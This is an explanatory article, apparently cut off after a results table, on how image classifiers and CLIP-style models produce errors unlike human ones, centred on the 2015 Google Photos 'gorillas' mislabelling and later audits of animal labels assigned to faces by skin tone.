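# Why machine-learning errors differ from human errors: people mislabelled in photo tagging and sketches recognised only from the usual view

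## How a classifier arrives at a label, and how its errors are compared with a person's

Image classification means naming what a picture shows. Since the early 2010s, most programs that do it have learned from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Photo libraries use them to make snapshots searchable, and drawing games use them to guess what players have drawn. Some of their mistakes are ones that nobody looking at the same picture would make. In 2015, Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas. Sketch recognisers have failed on ordinary objects because they were drawn from an angle that few people choose. To explain such errors, we need to know how a program gets from a grid of pixels to a word, and to judge how far they differ from human errors, we need a way to compare the two.

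### Training

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to give an image one or more labels from a list, called its label set. Apple's *Photos* (2019), a technical brief on the iPhone's photo app, uses trees as an example. Engineers supply pictures of trees with the label "tree", and training turns these into a general pattern that the program can apply to new pictures.

The program contains a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, often millions. The network takes in pixel values and produces a score for each label. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe the goal as a function that "puts a large positive weight on the best guess" and a large negative weight on every other label. Before training, the adjustable numbers are arbitrary, and so are the scores. The computer runs labelled images through the network a batch at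 a time, measures how badly the scores fit the right labels, and changes each number slightly to improve the fit. Enough repetitions produce a working classifier, though no step includes a description of what a tree is.

Much depends on the loss, the measure of how badly the classifier's output fits the correct labels. To test a finished classifier, the Cambridge notes use the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, averaged over the test images. Training needs a smoother loss, because a tiny change to the classifier's settings rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The computer raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. It then takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's share. If a photograph of a woman gets a share of 0.6 for "person", the loss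 is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 went to "statue" or to "gorilla".

*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) notes that conventional training counts every mistake equally. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) show why this is a problem with the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a lamppost for a tree is a minor error but mistaking a person for a tree is a serious one. One remedy they propose is to arrange the labels in a family tree and change the loss so that an answer from a distant branch is penalised more heavily. That would help the car, but it would probably do little about the 2015 error of labelling people as gorillas. The two are close together in a biological family tree, and the label is offensive because of a history of racist abuse that no taxonomy contains.

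The loss is also an average over all the training images, so the mix of images matters as well as their number. This mix, including how often each kind of person, object and view occurs, is called the training distribution. If side views of teapots outnumber views from above by a thousand to one, errors on the views from above barely change the average, and training does little to correct them. Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, describes a mismatch between training and use in the tagger that Google had just built. The 5,000 training images for each label came from the web, where a picture of a flower tends to be a careful close-up of a single bloom. The tagger had to label people's own snapshots, in which the flower may be off to one side among many other things.

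An image is out of distribution for a particular system if images of its kind were rare or absent in that system's training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blurred and grainy photographs were out of distribution for networks trained on ImageNet, a curated collection of labelled photographs, but are common in the huge web scrapes used to train newer models.

The loss also does not distinguish between good and lucky reasons for a right answer. If almost every cow in the collection stands in a field, grass becomes useful evidence for "cow", and the classifier may then miss a cow on a beach. A shortcut is a feature, like the grass, that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

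### Tags and thresholds

A snapshot may show several things worth labelling, or none, so a photo tagger can return several labels or none rather than always the one with the top score. Apple describes its own tagger as a multilabel network with more than a thousand labels. Such a network scores each label separately, usually between 0 and 1, so "beach" and "dog" can both score high. The product then hides any label that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a picture that scores 0.93 for "beach", 0.84 for "dog" and 0.41 for "sunset" appears in searches for beaches or dogs but not for sunsets.

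Setting the threshold is as much a commercial judgement as a technical one. A low threshold lets many wrong pictures into the search results, while a high one leaves out many right ones. Google leaned towards caution in 2013, in its choice of labels as well as its threshold. Rosenberg's team began with about 2,000 labels, based on the most popular ones on Google+ Photos, and launched with the 1,100 most precise, those most often right when the tagger applied them.

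Precision is also an average, however. When a single threshold is used, whether a label is shown depends only on its score, so a harmful label (one that demeans the person shown, such as the name of an animal) appears at 0.85 just as "beach" does. The user sees only the tag, not whether its score was 0.81 or 0.99. A company that wants more caution about some labels has to manually set a higher threshold for them or remove them from the label set.

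Testing can miss the problem for much the same reason. Apple says it measured the iOS 16 tagger's average precision partly on photo libraries that imitate a typical user's. An error that is rare in typical libraries barely affects this average, however serious the error is. Apple says it also checks separately for bias before release and collects extra images where it finds weaknesses, including some of people of diverse appearance.

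### Matching a picture to a phrase

Apple at first trained the core of its photo tagging system on a few million labelled pictures, and later on more. The core of the iOS 16 tagger learned instead from a few hundred million images paired with text, although photo search still used a fixed list of tags.

A vision-language model is trained on images together with text, and matches images to phrases or answers questions about them. OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example of the matching kind. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a direction in space. Each round of training uses 32,768 images with their texts, and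 adjusts both networks so that each image's direction moves closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other 32,767. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

CLIP is trained without a label set. To make a classifier out of it, a developer writes a phrase for each label, usually on the pattern "a photo of a donkey", runs the phrases through the text network and stores the resulting vectors. The classifier compares each new image with every phrase and chooses the label whose phrase is most similar. *Generative Models* (2026), a recent overview, describes the stored vectors as fixed classification weights. They replace the weights that the last stage of an ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples. The wording of the phrases therefore matters. Radford and colleagues note that the text network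 cannot tell from the bare word "boxer" whether it means a breed of dog or an athlete.

The classifier multiplies the similarities by a factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and then turns them into shares by the same conversion as in cross-entropy. A factor that large turns small differences in similarity into large differences in share. Suppose a picture of a donkey has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a donkey", 0.25 to "a photo of a horse" and 0.20 to "a photo of a bicycle". At a factor of 100, the shares are about 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%. If the donkey phrase is removed from the list, the share for "a photo of a horse" rises above 99%, even though the picture, the networks and the similarity of 0.25 are unchanged.

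Because the shares of the listed phrases must add up to 1, the method returns the nearest phrase, however far away it is. A high share is therefore no evidence that the right phrase was on the list, and a threshold on the share would have accepted the horse. A developer can set a minimum for the raw similarity instead, but the basic method has none. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP can assign only concepts that a developer has listed, and that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". If the list includes "gorilla" but no phrase that fits the person in the picture, the method may label the person a gorilla. Models that answer in free text, as current AI assistants do, have no such list, though the training distribution still shapes what they write.

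### Comparing errors

A person looking at the same picture draws on years of walking round objects, picking them up and turning them over, and so knows what a chair looks like from behind or from above. Li and colleagues mention that even infants can perceive a partly hidden object as a whole. People also know that a donkey is alive and a bicycle is not, and that a few pencil lines can stand for a pig. They have a sense of which mistakes matter, so someone unsure about a figure in a dim photograph can just say "a person". Labelled pictures play a small part in this learning, whereas CLIP trained on 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, which Radford and colleagues calculate would take 405 years to view at one a second.

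None of this need show in the number of mistakes. A person and a classifier can each get 90 pictures out of 100 right and fail on entirely different tens, the person on blurred pictures, say, and the classifier on sharp ones from an odd angle. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compare observers image by image. Their score, error consistency, expresses how far two observers fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

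kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which two independent observers with the same accuracies as these would agree by chance. It equals the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong. Subtracting expected from observed agreement corrects for chance, and dividing the result by 1 minus expected agreement gives complete agreement a score of 1.

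If the person and the model each label 90 of 100 images correctly, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share five of their ten errors, both are wrong on 5 images and both are right on 85, so observed agreement is 0.90 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If they share only one error, observed agreement falls to 0.82 and kappa to 0, although each is still right on 90 images.

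| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

When a model and a person are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.44 is what would result if the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 44% of the images and answered independently on the rest (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

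The kappa score records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person calls a donkey a horse and a model calls it a bicycle, that counts as agreement, and a harmful label counts the same as any other wrong one. Rosenberg informally drew a distinction that the score omits, between errors a person might well make, such as mistaking a goat for a dog, and errors that look like nonsense, such as mistaking a tree for a dog. A high kappa does not prove that two observers work in the same way, because different procedures can give identical outputs, as Geirhos and colleagues stress. A kappa near 0 is more informative, because observers that use the same method should get the same images wrong.

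The comparison also has to give people and the classifier the same task. Li and colleagues showed people each picture for 2.5 seconds and had them click on one of 16 icons, much as a classifier picks from its label set. Free answers would have let people use words that were not among the model's labels.

People do not all fail on the same images, so a kappa of 1 is the wrong target for a model. The usual reference is the human-human ceiling, which is the error consistency between pairs of people. If pairs of people average 0.4, a model that reaches 0.4 with people is as similar to a person, by this measure, as another person is. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, divides a model's kappa by the human-human figure for the same kind of image.

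The ceiling should be interpreted carefully because kappa cannot be high when two accuracies are far apart. Suppose a person labels 95 of 100 images correctly and a model labels 60 correctly. Even if the model mislabels every image that the person mislabels, kappa is only 0.15. Klein and colleagues point out that pairs of people tend to have similar accuracies, so they can reach a higher kappa than a person paired with a weak model.

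Rare errors cause a bigger problem. If the person and the model each label 99 of 100 images correctly, kappa is 1 when their single errors fall on the same image and −0.01 when they fall on different images, so a single image determines the result. When exactly one observer is perfect, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. When both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 images per observer and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, with 90% as the upper limit. By that standard, the worked example has far too few images, and its accuracy is at the upper limit.

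Experimenters therefore make the pictures harder, for instance by reducing objects to outlines or silhouettes, until people start to mislabel them too. The resulting kappa describes errors on hard pictures. It doesn't apply to a clear snapshot that everyone would label correctly, because there are no human errors for the classifier's error to coincide with.

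## Google Photos labels two Black people as gorillas, 2015

In June 2015, Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had filed pictures of him and a friend at a concert under "Gorillas", though any person would have seen that they showed two people.

### From the launch to the removal of the label

Google had released the app that May. It sorted users' pictures into albums by what they showed and let users search them without labelling them by hand. The New York Times reported in *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) that executives at the launch had demonstrated searches for landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower and for particular breeds of dog. But in ordinary use, the app mistook dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and it labelled a picture of a skateboarder's bloody elbow "food".

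Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was half-watching an awards show on Sunday 28 June when he noticed that the app had begun sorting his pictures, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). It had recognised his brother's graduation. The screenshot he posted on Twitter also shows albums of airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, on which the technology had worked well, according to CBS News in *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The "Gorillas" album held selfies of Alciné with a friend, who is also Black. He asked Google what sample images it had collected to get this result, and said the app was doing this only with photos of the two of them together.

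Yonatan Zunger, chief architect of Google's social network Google+, replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine the account. In tweets reproduced in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015), Alciné reported that two photos still came up when he searched for "gorilla" or "gorillas". Zunger answered that the app should no longer be making albums with that label, and that searches were mostly fixed but could still turn up photos in which the software had failed to detect a face. The first repair therefore seems to have withheld the label wherever the software detected a face, which would have given no protection in photos where it missed the person's face.

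Google then removed nearly everything related to gorillas, including the label and the ability to search for it. The New York Times described the removal as temporary. A spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". The BBC reported in *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* that Zunger promised longer-term work on words to be careful about in photos of people and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

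Zunger also described the mislabelling as an ordinary machine-learning error that the history of racism made particularly bad. Tagging white people as lemurs or babies as seals "wouldn’t have been a big deal", he wrote in a tweet quoted in PetaPixel's *Google Apologizes After Photos App Autotags Black People as ‘Gorillas’* (2015). He said that Google's software had earlier tagged people of all races as dogs, and that it had not analysed skin tones and lighting well enough to recognise faces reliably.

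Rosenberg wrote in 2013 that the errors his team at Google saw when testing its photo tagger often seemed reasonable to people, such as mistaking a donkey for a dog or a banana slug for a snake. Mistaking a dog for a horse fits that description, but mistaking a person for a dog or a gorilla does not. Rosenberg was reporting impressions from development and gave no error rates for different groups of people, and it is unclear how much of the 2013 system was still in use in 2015.

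### What caused the error

Google seems never to have published a technical account. In July 2015 it told The New York Times that it was still working out exactly how the mistake had happened. The most direct evidence came from two former employees who had worked on the technology and spoke to the newspaper for *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

The former employees said that the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas because Google had put too few photos of Black people in the collection used to train it. They also said that the company had missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release. Their account fits Zunger's promise in 2015 to improve recognition of dark-skinned faces. A Google spokesman also told the newspaper that the company had since diversified its image datasets. But the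 newspaper did not name the two former employees or give figures for the make-up of the collection.

Alciné (2025), in *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent*, recalls that some public figures defended Google at the time by saying it had taken care to photograph diverse people. Alciné replies that a company may collect enough data to satisfy its internal checks and still leave old assumptions in place, and that photography itself developed around white skin. Even if Google did make an effort to include Black people, that doesn't tell us what share of the final collection they made up.

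A shortage of training photos of Black people would explain why the tagger failed to recognise a person, but not why it gave "gorilla" a high score. Nobody at Google has publicly confirmed the reason for that, but a likely one is that the network used colour as a shortcut. Suppose that each label had 5,000 training pictures, as in Rosenberg's system, and that those for "person" included 100 of Black people, while all those for "gorilla" showed a dark face. Gorillas would then make up 98% of the training pictures with a dark face, and the network could lower its loss considerably by treating a dark face as evidence for "gorilla". With 1,000 pictures of Black people, gorillas would still make up 83%. Adding photos helps, but colour remains a good predictor until there are a great many of them or the network has learned the differences in shape.

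Colour alone can't explain the error, because the app made it only with the photos of Alciné and this one friend. Something else about those pictures must have contributed, probably low contrast. Concerts are usually dim, and in an underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person, the eyes, nose and mouth may differ from the skin around them by only a few levels of brightness, while the outline of the head remains visible. Zunger's remarks about lighting and undetected faces support this explanation. Years later, Google named blurred portraits as a consistent concern for people with darker skin in *Image equity*, though that page is about the Pixel 6 phone's camera. Brightening the original pictures and running the 2015 tagger on them again would test the explanation directly, but nobody outside Google could do that. The effect of low contrast would also depend on the training data, because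 a network that had learned from many dim photographs of Black people would have had a better chance of labelling these correctly.

Google's tagger could make this error because its label set included "gorilla". But if the tagger only applied labels that scored above a threshold, "gorilla" must have had a high score, not just a higher one than the other labels, and its inclusion in the label set doesn't explain why.

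If Google used ordinary cross-entropy as its training objective, the penalty for a mistake did not depend on the harm it could cause, so training did nothing special to prevent this one. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, told WNYC that people would have to explain such mistakes to the machine, with thousands or millions of examples. An easier measure is to multiply the penalty for this one confusion by a large number. The network would then be less likely to answer "gorilla", but without understanding anything about racism, and it could remain as bad as before at recognising Black people.

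The lack of testers explains how the error reached the public. Suppose the fault affected one Black user in 500 and hardly anyone else. A trial with 20 Black testers would have about a 4% chance of finding it, and a trial with 500 would have about 63%. Google has not published the true rate, so we can't say how large a trial it needed. Years later, Google's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals. Internal testing caught the problem, and Google fixed it before users had access to the product, a person who worked there told The New York Times.

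Of these explanations, the shortage of training photos has the best support, though poor contrast probably made the error more likely in these pictures. If the single source on the Nest case is right, the same kind of confusion recurred in a different product, which suggests that the 2015 error was not a one-off.

### Flickr and Facebook

Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had made a similar error before Google, when the automatic tags it introduced in May 2015 labelled Black people as "apes". Flickr also tagged photographs of concentration camps as "jungle gyms", WNYC reported. Newser's *Google Sorry for Labeling Blacks as 'Gorillas'* (2015) adds that the tags "ape" and "animal" appeared on pictures of both white and Black people. Together with Zunger's remark about dogs, this suggests that taggers of the period confused people with animals fairly generally. If so, a shortage of Black people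 in the training photos would make taggers confuse them with animals more often, and would affect which animal the taggers chose.

In 2021 Facebook asked people who had watched a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". The Daily Mail had uploaded the video more than a year earlier, in June 2020, WNYC reported in *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). Facebook called the prompt an unacceptable error and switched off the whole topic recommendation feature while it looked for the cause, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Apologizes for Automated ‘Primates’ Label on Video of Black Men*. These single incidents don't show how often such errors happen, but researchers have since measured how often other systems give people animal labels.

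### The cost of showing the label

Removing a label is a crude repair, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Let *p* be the probability that a "gorilla" tag is right, and suppose for simplicity that every wrong one lands on a person. The app should show the tag only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

This is the same as requiring *p* to exceed harm / (harm + benefit). Tagging a dog as a horse does about as much harm as a correct tag does good, so the limit is 0.5. If a correct "gorilla" tag has a benefit of 1 and a wrong one does harm of 10,000, *p* must exceed 10,000 / 10,001, or about 0.9999.

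A tagger can score a picture at 0.9999 and still fall short of the requirement, because a network's scores need not match how often it is right. To establish with 95% confidence that *p* exceeds 0.9999, Google would have to check about 30,000 pictures that the tagger had labelled "gorilla" and find no person in any of them.

The limit is even harder to reach because gorillas are rare in people's photo libraries. Suppose a billion photos include 10,000 of gorillas and 500 million of people. If the tagger found 9,000 of the gorillas and mislabelled only one in every 10 million pictures of people, its error rate on people would be very low by most standards. It would still tag 50 pictures of people as gorillas, so *p* would be 0.994. To get *p* above 0.9999, it would have to average less than one such mistake across the billion photos.

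In 2024 Google said in *Ask Photos* that people upload over 6 billion photos a day to Google Photos. At that volume, an error that occurs once in 100 million photos would happen about 60 times a day. People presumably uploaded fewer photos in 2015, but the company was planning for growth, and a single screenshot had been enough to cause a scandal.

The app could use a separate program to look for people and suppress the label "gorilla" whenever it found one. If each program failed once in 10,000 photos and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same photo only once in 100 million. But two programs that had both been trained on too few photos of Black people, or that were both less accurate in dim light, would tend to fail on the same photos. Zunger's tweet about undetected faces suggests that Google encountered this problem within hours.

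The conclusion depends on the figure of 10,000, which is invented. With a harm of 100, the limit falls to 0.990 and the tagger just described would pass. Alciné writes that because of the real incident he had to hide his friend's identity for two years, and that he moved from New York to California. Other people given the same label might not have minded, or might never have seen it. But few people need a computer's help to find their pictures of gorillas, so the benefit is small for nearly everyone and the ratio of harm to benefit could easily be in the thousands.

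### What became of the label

The removal was still in effect more than two years later. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) described a test with 40,000 images that included many animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A spokesperson confirmed that Google had blocked these words.

The block applied to words and left much of the recognition intact. Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well. WIRED could also find capuchin and colobus monkeys when it left out the word "monkey". When it uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two nonprofit organisations, some came up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". Google still allowed some of its other public machine-learning systems to detect gorillas.

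In 2023 The New York Times ran a smaller test of apps from four companies, using 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. By then Google Photos also returned no results for two of the animals it had found in 2018.

| Search in Google Photos | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
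| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |

Google's spokesman, Michael Marconi, said that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Without his statement, a failed search might have meant only that the app had missed one difficult photo, since there were so few images. Google Photos could still find lemurs, which Zunger had used in 2015 as his example of a harmless mistake.

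Apple Photos behaved similarly. It recognised other animals accurately but missed most primates, and its only results for "gorilla" were pictures containing the written word, such as a photo of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, so it is an inference that the company blocked the results deliberately. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals. Amazon Photos returned gorillas along with a range of other primates, and its results for other animals were equally broad.

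The newspaper also tried Google Lens, which identifies what is in a photograph. Lens suggested a dog's likely breed. It did not name a gorilla, but the similar pictures it retrieved were of other gorillas. The software could evidently group gorillas, but Google had chosen not to let it name them.

Margaret Mitchell joined Google after the incident, co-founded its Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team. She defended removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". In her view, people need to label gorillas too rarely to justify the risk of spreading a harmful stereotype. Because billions of people use Google's services, even a fault that affects one user in a billion will appear.

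Critics object that Google hid the fault without fixing it. A New York magazine article in the AI Incident Database (2018) called the block "a shoddy work-around", and AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* likewise says the company did not solve the problem. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked how people could trust such software in other situations. Ordóñez also suspected that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but chose not to, for fear of another scandal.

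Both sides have a point. The harm a wrong label can do is a good reason to withhold it, but withholding it doesn't show that the app now recognises Black people as reliably as white people. A photo that was once tagged as a gorilla might now have no tag. The block also removed the most visible evidence of errors, so when Marconi said that the technology had improved, users could not check this by searching for a gorilla. Google could have published error rates by skin tone for photos of people without restoring the label.

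Collecting better data has also caused problems. In 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on Android phones by adding face scans of people with dark skin to its training data. Contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

It is unclear how Google Photos handles gorillas today. In 2024 Google announced Ask Photos, a search feature built on its Gemini models, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the primate searches. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026) includes trouble finding a monkey at the zoo among users' complaints, but either a block or a poor search could cause that. Google Photos still seems to block some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a user's report from August that searches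 for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing in both Ask Photos and the older search, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. The 2018 block similarly stopped "monkey" but allowed "capuchin", though the cannabis report is not evidence of how Google Photos now treats primates.

### Do people make the same association?

One might object that people also associate Black people with apes. Racists have made the comparison for centuries, and psychologists have found traces of it in people who would reject it. In *Not Yet Human*, Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues (2008) showed students in the United States faces too briefly for them to notice, then a heavily degraded picture of an animal that became clearer frame by frame. The students indicated when they could recognise the animal. Compared with students shown no faces, they needed fewer frames to recognise an ape after Black faces and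 more after white faces. The faces made no such difference for other animals.

The association is also linked to the treatment of Black people outside the laboratory, which is more disturbing than a wrong tag in a photo library. In another experiment, white students who had first seen ape-related words were more inclined to think that police were justified in beating a suspect they believed was Black. Goff and colleagues also searched newspaper coverage of defendants convicted in capital cases. Articles about Black defendants contained more ape-related language than articles about white ones, and such language was more common in coverage of defendants whom the state later executed. The newspaper finding is a correlation, and the details of the crimes may partly explain the wording.

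The experiments are not evidence that people make the tagger's mistake. The animals in the first experiment really were apes, and the students recognised them a little sooner or later depending on the faces they had just seen. Nobody had to identify a person, so the results give no reason to expect that someone looking at Alciné's selfies would take the friends for gorillas. A racist who uses the word for a Black person knows that the target is human, which is why it works as an insult. People can therefore associate Black people with apes and still recognise them as human. The tagger could have mislabelled the friends without that association, if all it had learned was that dark faces in its training pictures usually belonged to gorillas.

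Human racism could still have entered the system through its training images. Rosenberg's team took these from the web, where some people attach racist captions to photographs of Black people. If such photographs had been among the examples for "gorilla", the tagger would have learned the insult from them. No one has reported evidence that this happened, and the two former employees spoke of missing photos rather than mislabelled ones.

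## Tests of how often people are given animal labels, 2021 to 2026

The 2015 screenshot showed that a photo tagger could label people as gorillas, but not how often this happened or which people were affected. To measure the error rate, researchers need photographs of people, a set of labels and a rule for what counts as an error. Tests since 2021 have produced rates between zero and 73%, and much of the difference comes from the label sets and the rules.

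### OpenAI's audit of CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI tested CLIP, its model for matching images to text, on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age. CLIP chose one of 21 labels for each face. Fourteen combined one of FairFace's seven racial categories with a gender, so nearly every adult had a label that fitted. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

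CLIP chose an animal label for 14.4% of the photographs of Black people, compared with 7.6% for Indian people, 5.5% for white people and zero for East Asian people. It chose crime labels less often for Black people (16.4%) than for white people (24.9%) or Indian people (24.4%), so the higher rate for Black people was specific to the animal labels.

Photographs of children had the highest error rates. OpenAI tried adding one more label, "child", and measured how often CLIP chose either an animal or a crime label:

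| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

A phrase about a man or a woman probably matches a toddler's face poorly, but CLIP has to choose the closest phrase on its list. Adding "child" to the list gave most toddlers a better match. The network and the photographs were the same in both runs, so the rate, whether 30% or 2%, depends on the label set as much as on the model.

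The missing "child" label explains little about adults, whose rates hardly moved when it was added. It probably doesn't explain the gap between races either, because children of every race lacked the same label. However, OpenAI reported the label's effect by age and not by race, so it is unclear how much of the 14.4% came from photographs of children.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test on 14 publicly available CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B, collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned images from the web. The researchers kept the seven offensive labels but replaced the other 14 with a single one, "human being". They tested the models on 597 studio portraits of adults in identical grey T-shirts, all under the same lighting.

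Every model's scores for the four animal labels were close to zero. These scores contradict the paper's conclusion, in one passage, that the models chose animal labels over "human being". The models often chose "criminal" instead. The largest ones gave this label to 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latin faces, 61% of white faces and 28% of Asian faces.

It is unclear why the animal labels disappeared. Studio lighting avoids the dim, low-contrast pictures that probably contributed to the 2015 error, but the models and label set also differed from OpenAI's. Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse the results.

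### Meta's protocol

Researchers cannot compare models using results from tests with different label sets, so Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues at Meta set out a fixed procedure in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). The tester starts with a trained network. If it cannot yet produce labels, the tester trains it further on labelled pictures from ImageNet, including some labelled "face" and "people". The tester then runs the network on 2,982 face crops from Casual Conversations, a set of videos that Meta made with paid participants.

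For each face, the tester looks at the five labels with the highest scores and discards any with a share below 0.1. The face counts as an error if any remaining label is on a list of animal names that would insult a person, such as "gorilla", "swine" or "slug". The list also includes "prison", which the tester counts separately as a crime label. A label such as "beard" counts as possibly human. Including labels with very low scores would exaggerate the harm, because a product can ignore them.

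Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, applied the procedure to networks trained in different ways. One learned ImageNet's labels in the usual way. The others were first trained without labels to recognise when two altered crops came from the same picture. Some were trained this way on ImageNet, and others on a billion random public photographs from Instagram. The table gives the percentage of faces with an animal label.

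| First stage of training | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 2.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Instagram, without labels | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Instagram, without labels, much larger network | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The researchers concluded that training on unfiltered internet images produces fewer harmful labels than ordinary training on ImageNet. The first and last rows support that, but the second row suggests that the source of the images was not the main reason. The same network made slightly fewer errors after training on ImageNet without labels than after training on Instagram. A network trained to predict the hashtags on Instagram photographs also gave these faces more harmful labels than the networks first trained without labels.

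Training on Instagram images helped more with correct labels. The network trained on ImageNet's labels labelled 18% to 37% of faces "face" or "people", depending on the group. The largest network trained on Instagram did so for 57% to 93%, perhaps because Instagram users post many pictures of people, while ImageNet mostly shows objects.

The advantage also depended on the test pictures. When Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues used about 43,500 crops of people from everyday photographs, the Instagram networks were among the worst for harmful labels, mostly because of animal labels. Some of these may have been right, because a person can be riding a horse or holding a rabbit, and the procedure made allowances only for dogs and cats.

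*DINOv2* (2023), which introduced a later Meta network, gives further reason to doubt that unfiltered images are essential. Its developers trained the network without labels on a curated collection of images. They then followed nearly the same procedure, but left the network unchanged and trained only a final layer to produce labels. The rate of animal labels was 0.0% in every group. Meta's largest Instagram network also scored 0.0% when tested this way. The only harmful labels came from two pictures with background bars resembling those of a prison.

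However, finding no errors in a test of this size does not show that a product's error rate is acceptably low. About 1,300 of the faces belonged to darker-skinned people, and zero errors among 1,300 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 1 in 430. Even a far lower rate would be too high for a service as large as Google Photos.

### Rates of up to 73%

The highest rates come from Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), also at Meta, in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*. They used 26,358 face crops from the second version of Casual Conversations, which includes 5,567 people from seven countries. Participants gave their own age and gender, while the skin tone labels record their apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. According to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced the first version of the Casual Conversations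 videos, three of the scale's six types cover white skin, two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin. The earlier tests had divided people into a lighter and a darker half, but Hazirbas and colleagues compared the ends of the scale, which tends to make the gap larger.

One study tested CLIP in three sizes and BLIP-2, a later model also trained to write captions. The label set contained about 1,000 ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face". Twenty of the labels counted as harmful: 18 kinds of ape or monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". A model's labelling of a face counted as an error if at least three of the five highest-scoring labels were among those 20.

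| Model | Darkest skin | Lightest skin | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.9% | 21.6% | 3.4 | 51.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 44.5% | 6.7% | 6.6 | 37.8 |

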